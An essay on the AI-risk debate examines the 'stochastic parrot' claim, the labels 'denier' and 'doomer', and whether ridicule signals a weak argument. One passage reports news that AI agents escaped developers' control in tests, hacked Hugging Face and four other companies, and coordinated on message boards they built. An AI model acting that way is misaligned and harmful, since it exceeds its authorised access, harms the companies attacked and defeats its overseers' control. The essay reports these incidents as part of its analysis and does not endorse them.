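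By 2026, people who were impressed by AI were turning the phrase against those who had used it. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman lists what language models have achieved and adds that "this supposedly stupid parrot is improving itself now", though "stupid" is his own word. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, Bender told IEEE Spectrum that she had never meant the phrase as an insult or as a name for all AI. The text of the paper supports her on both points. But parrots are famous for repeating things mindlessly, so it is hardly surprising that people took the phrase as an insult.

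### Testing the claim about meaning

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also claims that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This goes further than the paper's definition of a stochastic parrot and is easier to test, because researchers can now look inside a language model for something like a model of the world.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, which the question did not mention. When they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found that, when Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it often had a rhyme word in place before it began the line. It is hard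 to call this haphazard stitching, but the researchers were studying their employer's product, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku because the company keeps the model's internal values private. The researchers also reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less favorable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model of the same general type on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' paths very well. But when they trained it further to state the forces acting on the planets, the force law it produced made no physical sense and looked nothing like Newton's. A model can therefore predict well without having found the structure behind what it predicts. This result and the earlier one could both be right, since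 a network might represent some things in an orderly way and rely on shortcuts for others.

Neither result would persuade a determined defender of the "stochastic parrot" label. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage line by line and allows that a language model may have a model of its own closed world, but he thinks that model captures how people talk rather than the state of the world they talk about. On that reading, the "Texas" activity inside Haiku is a record of how people write about Texas. Looking up a live train timetable also changes little in his view, because the model receives the timetable as more text. He finds it harder to accept the paper's claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, since companies now train models on human ratings of their answers.

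Salvaggio's reading protects the claim about meaning from discoveries about a model's insides. But if no such discovery could count against it, the claim is about what the word "meaning" requires, and a novice can't use it to predict what the model will do next.

### Testing the forecast about capability

Bregman thinks the skeptics have lost this argument. He writes that Chomsky, Bender and Gebru shared a central conviction that AI would soon hit a wall, and that this conviction has collapsed. The 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes no such prediction. Many people who repeated the phrase "stochastic parrot" did expect progress to stall, and the record of the past two years is evidence against them.

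Mathematics is a good test because other people can verify the answers. Bregman mentions a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI recruited former medalists to grade its solutions, which was a weaker check, but it published the solutions for anyone to read.

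Bregman also mentions old research problems, where the checking is more uneven. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once in October 2026, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many contain proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A novice should treat those results as claims by an interested party until other mathematicians have checked them.

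Bregman's evidence for rapid progress in general is a chart by the research group METR, which estimates the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He says this length doubles every three months. That matches METR's January 2026 figure of 89 days, though later estimates are nearer four months, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. The chart is at least an outside measurement, whereas his statement that AI writes more than 90 percent of the code inside leading laboratories depends on the companies' own reports. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was a little over 80 percent.

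The octopus story has turned out to be a poor forecast, since current models readily give advice on bears and sticks. Bender could correctly answer that the web is full of advice about both, which the octopus never saw. But then a lack of meaning no longer predicts failure on any subject that people have written a lot about. Success in mathematics is little evidence against her other claim, because a computer checks a Lean proof by its form alone, so a machine that only manipulated form could in principle produce a correct one.

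Bender now distinguishes the two claims more than many of her followers do. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender repeats that language models only manipulate form. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that there is no mind behind the text. She also argues that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent, and that this helps companies sell them.

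The dispute over catastrophe is about capability. A program that breaks into a power station does the same damage whether or not it knows what electricity is. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore doesn't require machines to understand anything in Bender's sense, and her argument about meaning doesn't answer it, even if she is entirely correct. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) relays another objection of hers, that stories of AI ending humanity are far from the present situation. This objection is relevant because it is about what machines can do, and it needs evidence of the kind METR collects.

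### "Denier" and "denialist"

People who warn about AI risk have no single name for skeptics as common as "doomer". The closest is "denier", or the more clinical "denialist".

Bregman openly borrows the label "denier" from the argument over climate change. His title refers to Al Gore's 2006 film, and he writes that liberals and academics now treat the threat of AI the way the right once treated global warming. He also compares how the two groups retreated. Climate deniers first said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, and then that it wouldn't be so bad. AI skeptics, he says, went from "it's only a parrot" to "it can't reason" to "no serious business uses it" to "it's a bubble". But he rarely shows the same person moving through these positions. A linguist who doubted in 2021 that models understand language did not change her position when an investor called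 AI stocks overpriced in 2025. Messer's claim that the doomers switched from warning about unemployment to warning about extinction has the same flaw.

Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (The Nation, 14 September 2026) makes a better case than its headline suggests. It describes a summer of incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their developers' control during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and planned the attack on message boards they had built. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and thought it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The companies have admitted most of this, so someone who insisted that nothing had happened would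 be denying established facts.

Hardly any skeptic says that, however. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative site that accuses a few people of profiting from AI hysteria, calls the attack real, impressive and concerning, but objects that hacking a well-known website is very different from hacking critical infrastructure. The Daily Wire and Cotra agree that the attack happened and disagree about how far it was from a catastrophe, so the label "denier" doesn't fit their disagreement.

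Other writers use the word for people who doubt AI's progress rather than its dangers. In the Big Think essay *The rise of AI denialism*, Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, argues that society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. The essay drew two replies in January 2026. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, objects in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) that Rosenberg confuses denialism with denial. Denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, whereas denial is an ordinary reaction to bad news. He calls the label "poisoning the well", which means prejudicing an audience against people before they speak. Stevens belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design and whose critics accuse it of denialism about evolution, so he has his own reasons to dislike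 the word, but his distinction is sound. He accepts that some claims would count as denialism, such as the claim that AI systems never improve.

In the other reply, *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) says that the label makes critics sound frightened, badly informed or wishful, when in fact they reject the premises of the conversation. She and Hanna wrote a book, *The AI Con*, to draw attention to the harm that AI products do now. Like Stevens, she complains that Rosenberg never names the "pundits" he argues with, and she is right. Rosenberg's diagnosis also attributes skeptics' opinions to a mood, as the label "doomer" does with proponents' opinions.

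The comparison with climate denial would be fair only if experts agreed about AI risk about as much as they do about the climate. Well over nine in ten climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, a conclusion they reached by studying a process already under way. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, was 5 percent. Experts have no consensus on the risk, so a skeptic who puts the chance at 1 percent isn't defying one, though a skeptic who says that only cranks take the danger seriously is wrong.

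Bregman's two rising lines are also different kinds of evidence. Physicists can explain how more carbon dioxide warms the planet, so rising emissions come with a well-tested account of the damage. METR's line shows growing capability, and predicting a catastrophe from it requires further argument, above all about whether people will keep control of the systems. Most informed skeptics disagree with that further argument.

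### Attacks on youth, schooling and intelligence

When Jacob Coxon appeared on CNN on 10 September 2026, The Daily Wire complained that "this random guy" had turned up on nearly every television station as an expert. Prospect had made the same complaint more politely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's credentials are even easier to attack, because he has no degree and never attended high school. His field barely existed when he began writing about it more than twenty years ago, so no university could have certified him in it, but that doesn't show that he mastered it.

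Skeptics also dismiss proponents with distinguished careers. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds it discouraging that "people who should know better" warn of an existential threat. It says the question is not whether they are right, "since they are not", and asks why they make such claims. Skeptics can thus dismiss someone like Coxon as too obscure to believe and someone like Geoffrey Hinton as having no excuse. If they could use one of these answers on every proponent, neither would tell a novice anything about the proponents' reasons.

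The CSIS essay does offer some evidence, a list of predicted catastrophes that never came. One item is a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, which the essay contrasts with 7 million deaths from COVID-19 in three years. That figure roughly matches the officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than the essay implies.

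People on the other side attack skeptics mainly as ignorant and out of date. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk ridicules a progressive writer who says she has never used ChatGPT. He compares her to a nineteenth-century priest who calls the railways the devil's work and boasts that he has never ridden on one. Bregman imagines skeptics who opened ChatGPT in 2023, saw it write a bad limerick and never used it again. He says he sometimes wants to shake them and ask whether they have actually used it.

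This criticism has some merit, because a person who has never tried a chatbot is poorly placed to judge what chatbots can do. Her inexperience matters much less if she is writing about the electricity they consume or the writers whose books trained them. Bregman is open to the same kind of attack, since he is a historian who says he has never written a line of code, yet he makes confident predictions about software. A skeptic's lack of technical training is no more disqualifying than his.

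Bender's reply to Rosenberg is also abusive in places. She calls his essay "very silly", shoddy and lazy, and introduces Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, as an "AI cheerleader (and business school professor)". She supports the charge of laziness by pointing to the missing names, but she gives no reason for the remark about Mollick's job, and a business professor is a sensible person to ask about AI in offices.

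### Which expertise the question requires

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) helps to separate these sneers from fair questions about competence. Ballantyne defines an epistemic trespasser as someone with expertise in one field who passes judgment in another, where they lack it. His opening example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who later promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found it did not work.

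Ballantyne points out that trespassing is hard to avoid because many important questions are "hybridized", meaning they require evidence or skills from more than one field. A trespasser may reply that their skills carry over to the new field. Sometimes they do, but Ballantyne thinks people assume this too easily and that most should be less confident outside their own subject.

The question of AI catastrophe is about as hybridized as a question can be. The usual argument for a serious risk has several steps, and each requires different knowledge:

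- Developers will build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. This calls on machine learning, the economics of computer chips and experience in forecasting.
- Some of those systems will pursue goals that nobody intended. This calls on knowledge of how training shapes a model, and on experiments that look for misbehavior.
- Such systems could do enormous damage before anyone stopped them. Specialists in computer security, biology and defense know most about this.
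- Companies and governments will fail to prevent it. Here historians, political scientists and people who have worked inside the companies have something to contribute.

Nobody is an expert on all four, so everyone who gives an overall probability is going beyond their expertise somewhere. Bender's training in linguistics is directly relevant to whether language models understand text, but much less relevant to whether an agent could take over a power grid. Coxon's work on pretraining gives him some authority on how fast models improve but little on biological weapons. He also reported that people inside the companies sincerely fear extinction. A junior employee needs no theoretical expertise to be a good witness to what colleagues believe, and Hubinger confirmed that he has this fear himself.

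To question someone's competence fairly, a critic has to identify the step in the argument that requires knowledge the person lacks. For example, a critic might ask, "Yudkowsky has never trained a large model, so what do people who have trained them make of his claims about training?" A novice can look for the answer to that question, whereas calling Yudkowsky a dropout doesn't help the novice assess those claims. Likewise, it is reasonable to ask whether a skeptic who calls chatbots useless has tried a recent one, but comparing her to a priest adds nothing to the question.

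Even relevant expertise may not tell a novice whom to believe. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks that fear is absurd. Ignorance of neural networks can't plausibly explain their disagreement, so a novice has to find out which of the four steps LeCun rejects and how the other two reply.

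## The view that ridicule is a warning sign

A novice trying to find out which step of an argument a critic rejects will sometimes find only a joke about the person who made the argument. On the first of the three views of ridicule, the novice should then trust the critic less. A critic who knows why an argument fails can persuade the audience by pointing to the weak step, often in a sentence or two, while one who doesn't know can still get a laugh. If most people give a good answer when they have one, those who only joke are less likely to have one.

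A joke is also safer than a reason for a speaker who might be wrong, because nobody can refute "Lol". A well-informed speaker should be fairly willing to risk being refuted, so avoiding that risk suggests that the speaker may not be well informed.

### Anderson's three criteria

The fullest philosophical support for this view comes from Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She asks how citizens can form responsible opinions about policies that depend on science they can't assess. Her answer is that they can judge the people who make the scientific claims, and that a high school education and the first few results of a web search are enough for the job. Citizens should look at three things:

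- competence, or whether a speaker has access to the evidence and the skill to evaluate it. Anderson ranks speakers from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists with doctorates in other fields, to active researchers and leaders of the field at the top.
- honesty. Conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading statistics count against a speaker, and so does persistently misrepresenting opponents or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.
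- epistemic responsibility, or whether a speaker responds to the evidence and arguments that other people raise.

The criterion of responsibility matters most for ridicule. A novice can't tell whether a scientist has carried out an experiment properly, so Anderson relies on a sign of careful work that outsiders can see, "responsive accountability to the community of inquirers". Accountable people answer when others with relevant expertise ask them to justify a claim. Anderson calls people dogmatic if they keep making the claim while ignoring objections, and arrogant if they expect others to accept it on their word alone.

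She lists four signs of irresponsibility: evading peer review, promoting crackpot theories in some other field, choosing to associate with crackpots, and "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation.

Her example of dialogic irrationality is an imaginary conversation. Someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils of one species in transition to another. A paleontologist answers with a series of fossils leading from Sinonyx, a four-legged land animal, to modern toothed whales. Along the series, the hind limbs gradually disappear, and the nostrils move to the top of the head and form a blowhole. The first speaker then repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist.

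Suppose the first speaker had said that two of the animals, Ambulocetus and Rodhocetus, can't be transitional because they were reptiles. This is false, but Anderson says it has the form of a rational response, so the speaker isn't guilty of dialogic irrationality. The test therefore detects only a failure to answer, not a bad answer. But a bad answer is still useful to a novice, who can look up whether Ambulocetus was a reptile.

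Anderson finds the same pattern in a real dispute over the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years that shows a steep recent rise. Critics published objections in 2003. The National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the substance of the results. One of the original researchers also published corrected work based on better data. Some opponents ignored all this and kept alleging fraud in the original paper.

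Ridicule, like repetition, can take the place of an answer. If the first speaker in the whale conversation had answered "Here come the whale people again", the fossil evidence would still be unanswered. A skeptic might say that AI can't have goals because it never evolved, and a proponent might reply that training can produce goals too, as when it makes a chess program play to win. If the skeptic then says only "Still scared of the toaster?", the skeptic has ignored the reply. A proponent who calls someone a denier for asking how an AI system would get control of a power grid has also ignored the question.

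Anderson's two signs about crackpots need more care in this dispute because they come close to guilt by association. Someone could use them to dismiss anyone who had shared a stage with a rationalist. Anderson limits them to theories that the general public already knows to be baseless, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, and the main beliefs of the two camps don't meet that condition.

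### Answers that stop a discussion

Avitabile and Demichelis extend Anderson's idea of responsibility to the way experts argue with the public. They start from six conditions for justified public trust that the philosophers Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus proposed in 2019. Besides familiar conditions such as honesty and reliable research, the list includes a less familiar one, that when public welfare is at stake, experts should agree with the public about which mistakes are worse. Irzik and Kurtulmus imagine a teacher with two assistants who supervise an exam. One accuses a student of cheating only when nearly certain, while the other would rather accuse an innocent student than let a cheat go. How far the teacher should trust an accusation depends partly on which mistake she would rather risk.

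Experts and the public can hardly reach such an agreement without talking to each other. Avitabile and Demichelis therefore add a seventh condition, that an expert's moves in an argument should not hamper public discussion when public interests are at stake. They also think that the public sometimes knows things that experts don't. Before a landslide at Italy's Vajont dam killed almost 2,000 people in 1963, scientists had disregarded warnings from local people that the valley's slopes were unstable.

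The condition draws on pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed. Pragma-dialecticians treat an argument as a joint attempt to resolve a disagreement, and a fallacy as a move that hampers the attempt. A reply of "lol" contains no reasoning, but it can still be a fallacy in this sense because it can stop an exchange of reasons. One of the theory's rules is that people must not prevent each other from putting forward or questioning a view, and mocking someone into silence would break it.

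Avitabile and Demichelis apply their condition to Crisanti's two answers to Borghi on Italian television. In the first, Crisanti dismissed Borghi's remark about Ioannidis and lockdowns. They interpret this as a claim that Borghi was wrong because he wasn't an expert, and they call it fallacious because it gives no relevant reason and ends the discussion of that point. Borghi's evidence was weak, since he was a politician reporting what a scientist had said, but they think even weak evidence deserves a hearing when the stakes are high enough.

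Crisanti's second answer, about the ecology of epidemics, gave viewers a reason they could take to another expert. When two experts disagree and each gives a reason, a viewer can ask each about the other's reason, even if the experts never meet. If they give only their conclusions, the viewer has nothing further to ask.

A critic could object that Crisanti's reason treated malaria and influenza alike. Mosquitoes spread malaria, whereas people breathe out the influenza virus, and that difference matters a great deal to whether a lockdown works. But the critic could make this objection only because Crisanti had given a reason. He also gave the dismissive answer in the same broadcast, so it was poor evidence that he had nothing better to say. A novice should probably disregard a single dismissal and start to distrust the speaker only when dismissals become a habit.

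### Graham's ranking

The programmer and investor Paul Graham, in *How to Disagree* (2008), offered internet users a simpler way to sort replies. He ranked seven ways of disagreeing, from worst to best:

- Level 0 is name-calling. Graham thinks that "The author is a self-important dilettante" carries no more weight than a crude insult.
- Level 1 is ad hominem. If a senator argues for higher senators' salaries, "Of course he would say that" may be relevant, but it doesn't refute him.
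- Level 2 is responding to tone, for example by complaining that an author is cavalier.
- Level 3 is contradiction, which states the opposite view with little or no evidence.
- Level 4 is counterargument, which adds reasoning or evidence but often addresses something slightly different from what the author said.
- Level 5 is refutation, which finds a mistaken passage, usually by quoting it, and explains the mistake.
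- Level 6 is refuting the central point, or something on which it depends.

Much of the abuse in disputes about AI ranks low as a form of argument. Calling someone a "doomer" without giving an argument is name-calling, and answering a claim with "he works for Meta" is ad hominem. Laughing at a claim without giving a reason is at best contradiction.

The ranking describes only the form of a reply, so it can't show who is right. Graham accepts that a reply at level 6 may be completely mistaken, but he holds that a reply at level 2 or below is always unconvincing. A novice can therefore use the ranking to rule out some replies, but not to decide which of the rest to accept. Graham also warns that some replies look better than they are, such as those that quote a passage only to insult it, or that correct small mistakes to discredit an opponent.

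Graham comes closest to treating ridicule as a warning sign when he writes that there is much more meanness near the bottom of his ranking than at the top. He thinks that people with a real point don't need to be mean and that meanness gets in their way. He gives no data for this, though researchers have since applied his ranking to real disputes. He also says it is better to be flippant and correct than grave and wrong, so he wouldn't want readers to reject an argument because of its tone.

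A novice may not know enough to tell whether a critic has found the central point. One remedy comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who advises critics to begin by restating their opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent thanks them. Van Gelder (2019) pairs this advice with Graham's ranking in *disagree well criticise well*. Novices can often see whether a critic has followed it, because people who feel misrepresented tend to complain. Some complain without good cause, but if the critic quotes the disputed passage, readers can compare it with the restatement.

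### Bulverism

The writer C. S. Lewis described a more sophisticated way of avoiding a reply, which he called "Bulverism" after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, as Worldview Bulletin reproduces it, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realizes that he will never need to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain what caused their mistake.

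In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis insists that a critic must show that someone is wrong before explaining how the mistake came about. If a man has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank, the way to find out is to check his figures. His wish to be rich may explain an error once somebody has found one, but it can't show that there is one. In another passage from the same essay, quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says that all beliefs have causes and that some of those causes are reasons. A Bulverist, he says, tries to show that only his own side has reasons.

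Both camps in the AI dispute provide examples. The CSIS essay comes close to a pure case because it assumes that proponents are wrong and then explains why they say such things, though it later lists failed predictions. Rosenberg does the same to skeptics when he explains their opinions as the first stage of grief. Andreessen mostly kept to Lewis's order in 2023, arguing that AI has no goals before calling "AI risk" a cult.

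A novice can't follow Lewis's advice exactly, because a novice by definition can't check the figures. A speaker's motives are therefore legitimate evidence for a novice, as Goldman says. But people who explain away their opponents' beliefs usually claim to understand the subject, so it is fair to ask whether they have checked the figures anywhere.

### When ridicule replaces a reply

This doesn't make rudeness a bad sign in itself. By Anderson's criterion, the bad sign is leaving refutations unanswered, which people can do politely. A company spokesperson who meets every objection with "We take these concerns very seriously" is as unresponsive as someone who laughs, while a rude critic may answer fully. Bender was abusive about Rosenberg's essay, but he would have to address her complaint about its unnamed pundits whatever her tone.

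Ridicule should therefore count against a speaker when it replaces a reply, but not when it accompanies one. A novice can try to tell the difference by restating the remark without the joke. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster becomes the claim that AI has no goals because it never evolved, which other people can examine, whereas "Haaaaaa" contains no claim. Ridicule that comes with a reply can still be a fault if it relies on a caricature, because Anderson counts persistent misrepresentation as a sign of dishonesty.

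How much a missing reply matters also depends on what the speaker left unanswered. Anderson doesn't require scientists to respond to every alternative theory, and she applies her criterion only where one can verify that a dialogue has taken place. The people who laughed at Coxon's posts were reacting to a warning that one of his former colleagues thought lacked detail and evidence, so they had less to answer than someone who laughs at a detailed argument. Some of them may also have answered the argument at length elsewhere, and a novice who has seen only the laugh should check before assuming that they haven't.

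Someone who ridicules an opponent instead of replying may still be right, and someone else may be able to explain why. If Anderson's paleontologist had only mocked the person who rejected evolution, listeners would have had no reason to trust her, but it would still be true that whales evolved from land animals. A novice who stops relying on a mocker should look for a better advocate of the same position before moving toward the other side.

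### Whether novices can apply the test

All of this assumes that novices can recognize when a reply is missing. In *Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens*, published in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, Barimah (2022) argues that Anderson expects too much of ordinary people. He doubts that a high school education teaches anyone to detect plagiarism or invented data, or to judge from journal articles whether experts agree.

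His example is a dispute in Ghana during the West African Ebola outbreak that began in 2014. The country's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of an Ebola vaccine, and the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences objected that they were unsafe. Ghanaians couldn't easily rank the scientists on each side, because both bodies made their statements as institutions. Most people relied on radio and television rather than the web, and a rumor spread that the trials were meant to bring Ebola into the country. Parliament suspended the trials. It allowed them again five months later, but they never took place.

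Barimah's objection is strongest against Anderson's criteria of competence and honesty and her advice on finding a consensus. Anderson's defenders can answer that dialogic irrationality is easier to spot, since noticing that a speaker has repeated a claim takes no expertise. That is a good answer for people who can read the whole exchange, but it would have helped less in Ghana, where people heard about the dispute from journalists who, according to Barimah, sensationalized it. Novices who follow the AI dispute through screenshots of other people's posts are in a similar position.

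Another difficulty is that a novice must recognize a refutation to notice that nobody has answered it. This is easy with whales, because a list of transitional fossils plainly bears on the claim that there are none. It is harder when a skeptic says that a language model only predicts the next word, a proponent cites Anthropic's experiments on Claude's internal activity, and the skeptic repeats the original claim. The skeptic may be ignoring the evidence, or may think, as Salvaggio does, that such activity only reflects how people talk. A novice can't tell which without understanding the experiments. However, the skeptic could explain in one more sentence why the experiments don't refute the claim, and it is reasonable to expect this of someone who wants to be believed.

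Fluent speakers also have an advantage, as Goldman conceded. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, adds that judging experts by their performance in argument favors people who can spend money on communication and disadvantages people debating in a second language. Anderson's criterion is less biased in these ways than Goldman's dialectical superiority, because even a clumsy answer satisfies it. But a quick joke can make observers think that an opponent who answered slowly and carefully didn't answer.

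Anderson acknowledges that people's values also affect their judgment. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues asked people to judge climate authors with strong academic credentials. When the authors said that global warming was a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, compared with 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors said that the risk was low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. If values can change how people see a professor's credentials, they can probably also change whether a joke looks like an evasion. A novice can guard against this by imagining that the other side had made the same joke.

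Anderson's example was climate change, a favorable case because experts largely agree about it. Michael Fuerstein objected that a web search on supply-side economics turns up only confusing terminology. She replied that this shows a democratic deficit, and that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide clearer sources. AI risk is more like supply-side economics than climate change in this respect. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus, but a voter who has to decide on an AI law this year can't wait.

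Barimah wants experts to do more of the work by telling the public about their qualifications, their track record and how far other experts agree, and he wants science journalists to check what the experts say. Clark suggests that novices delegate some of the assessment, although they would then have to choose a trustworthy delegate. A critic who posts a joke about an argument could apply a simpler version of Barimah's proposal by linking to a full reply, so that readers don't have to guess whether one exists.

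## The view that ridicule can be deserved and useful

According to the second of the three views of ridicule, some claims are too absurd to deserve a patient answer, and laughing at them shows the public this faster than a rebuttal would. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who is director of research at Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, defend this view openly. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they read aloud from documents that promote AI or warn of its power, and make fun of them. In *AI Hell in a Handbasket*, Bender and Hanna (2025) give their slogan as "ridicule as praxis", where praxis means putting ideas into action.

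### "Ridicule as praxis"

Bender and Hanna's podcast began because answering hype takes so much work. They recall in *The AI Con* that in 2022 Bender found a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that would take about an hour to read. She thought every paragraph was full of hype, but the idea of countering each one exhausted her, so she and Hanna mocked the post on a livestream instead, in the style of a television comedy whose characters heckle bad science fiction films. A company can pay people to write long, confident documents, and critics who had to answer each one in full would have time for nothing else. Mocking the post was also slow, however, and took more than the hour they had planned.

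Bender and Hanna also think that ridicule is good for the audience. Bender told GeekWire that it gets people into the habit of refusing ridiculous claims, and that laughing at them feels empowering. *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), an interview for This Is Hell!, compares ridicule to pointing out that the emperor wears no clothes. In that story, each courtier praises the invisible clothes because the others do and nobody wants to look stupid, so their agreement is worth no more than that of the followers of Goldman's guru. The child who speaks up makes it easier for everyone else to say what they see. Ridicule could do the same for people who believe AI companies mainly because everyone around them seems to. But a novice can't check a forecast of human extinction the way the crowd could check the child's claim, by looking at the emperor.

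Bender and Hanna's main example of an idea taken more seriously than it deserves is "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. At a Senate forum in late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for theirs, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna write that such numbers come from fantasy rather than data, and that mathematical notation makes them look sophisticated. They contrast these numbers with harm that has already happened. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a picture of a thief.

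The spread of answers supports part of their complaint. Estimates that range from 0 to 90 percent in the same room don't measure much. The spread shows that the people in the room didn't know how large the danger was, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

Both also hold that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna says that the people who warn about AI are often the same people who promote it, and gives the *AI 2027* scenario's lead author as an example. According to KQED's computer-generated transcript, she says that he works at OpenAI. He had left the company, so he is a poor example of someone advertising its products.

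Ridicule is only part of their method. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender lists questions that anyone can ask about a system without knowing how it works. They include what goes in, what comes out, whether the input could be enough to produce the output, how the makers tested the system, who benefits from it, and who it might harm. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, she says, but a photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal, because "criminal" is a social category and not a feature of the face. Ridicule seems entirely fair here, because the claim that a photograph can identify a criminal is absurd for a reason that fits into one sentence, so a joke can convey the whole objection.

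Their case depends partly on the power of the companies they mock, but they also mock people outside those companies. Mulvihill (2026), in *CBR*, quotes a passage of the book that urges readers to make fun of a friend who posts AI-generated art and to "troll the hell out of them", though such a friend lacks a company's power. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, turned to a panel on the existential threat of AI hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, who is powerful but doesn't sell AI products.

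### Solemn claims and public platforms

The third Earl of Shaftesbury, an English philosopher, made a similar case for ridicule in *A Letter Concerning Enthusiasm* (1708). He discussed the French Prophets, Protestant refugees in London who fell into trances and foretold miracles and divine judgment. Some people wanted to prosecute them. Shaftesbury preferred the puppet show that mocked them at Bartholomew Fair, because he thought persecution would only make them martyrs.

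In *Sensus Communis* (1709), Shaftesbury developed this into a general proposal. He argued that impostors rely on a grave manner, which is easy to fake and discourages questions. Joking about a subject therefore tests whether its gravity is genuine, because a belief that deserves respect will still deserve it afterward, while one that can't bear a joke is suspect. He took the idea from the ancient orator Gorgias, along with a less often quoted second half, that a joke that can't bear serious examination is false wit.

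Shaftesbury argued that merit survives ridicule and cited Socrates, whose reputation he thought had not suffered from Aristophanes' comedy about him. But in Plato's *Apology*, Socrates blames that comedy for some of the prejudice against him at his trial, which ended in a death sentence. This suggests that ridicule can take away respect a person deserves.

The philosopher Neil Levy gives a reason not to debate some views at all. In a 2019 article on "no-platforming", which means denying somebody a public stage, he argues that an invitation to speak at a university is second-order evidence in the speaker's favor, because universities usually invite people who have something worth hearing. Another speaker can rebut the arguments, but that doesn't remove the evidence from the invitation. A detailed rebuttal may even add to it, because a professor who spends an hour refuting a view implies that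 it deserves serious attention. If the view has no merit, the audience may leave too confident in it.

Levy's argument helps explain why a critic might choose ridicule, though he was not writing about it. If the critic stays silent, the public is left with the original claim, but a respectful reply lends the claim some dignity. Ridicule draws attention to the claim while signaling that it doesn't deserve respect.

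But an invitation misleads people only when the view is a poor one, and a novice is still trying to find out whether it is. Experts who already know the answer can use Levy's argument to decide how to behave, but novices can't use it to work out which experts have judged correctly. The argument is most convincing when nearly all experts reject a view. The survey by Katja Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers are far from rejecting the risk of extinction that widely. A particular story about how extinction would happen may have much less support, though.

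### Four jokes about *AI 2027*

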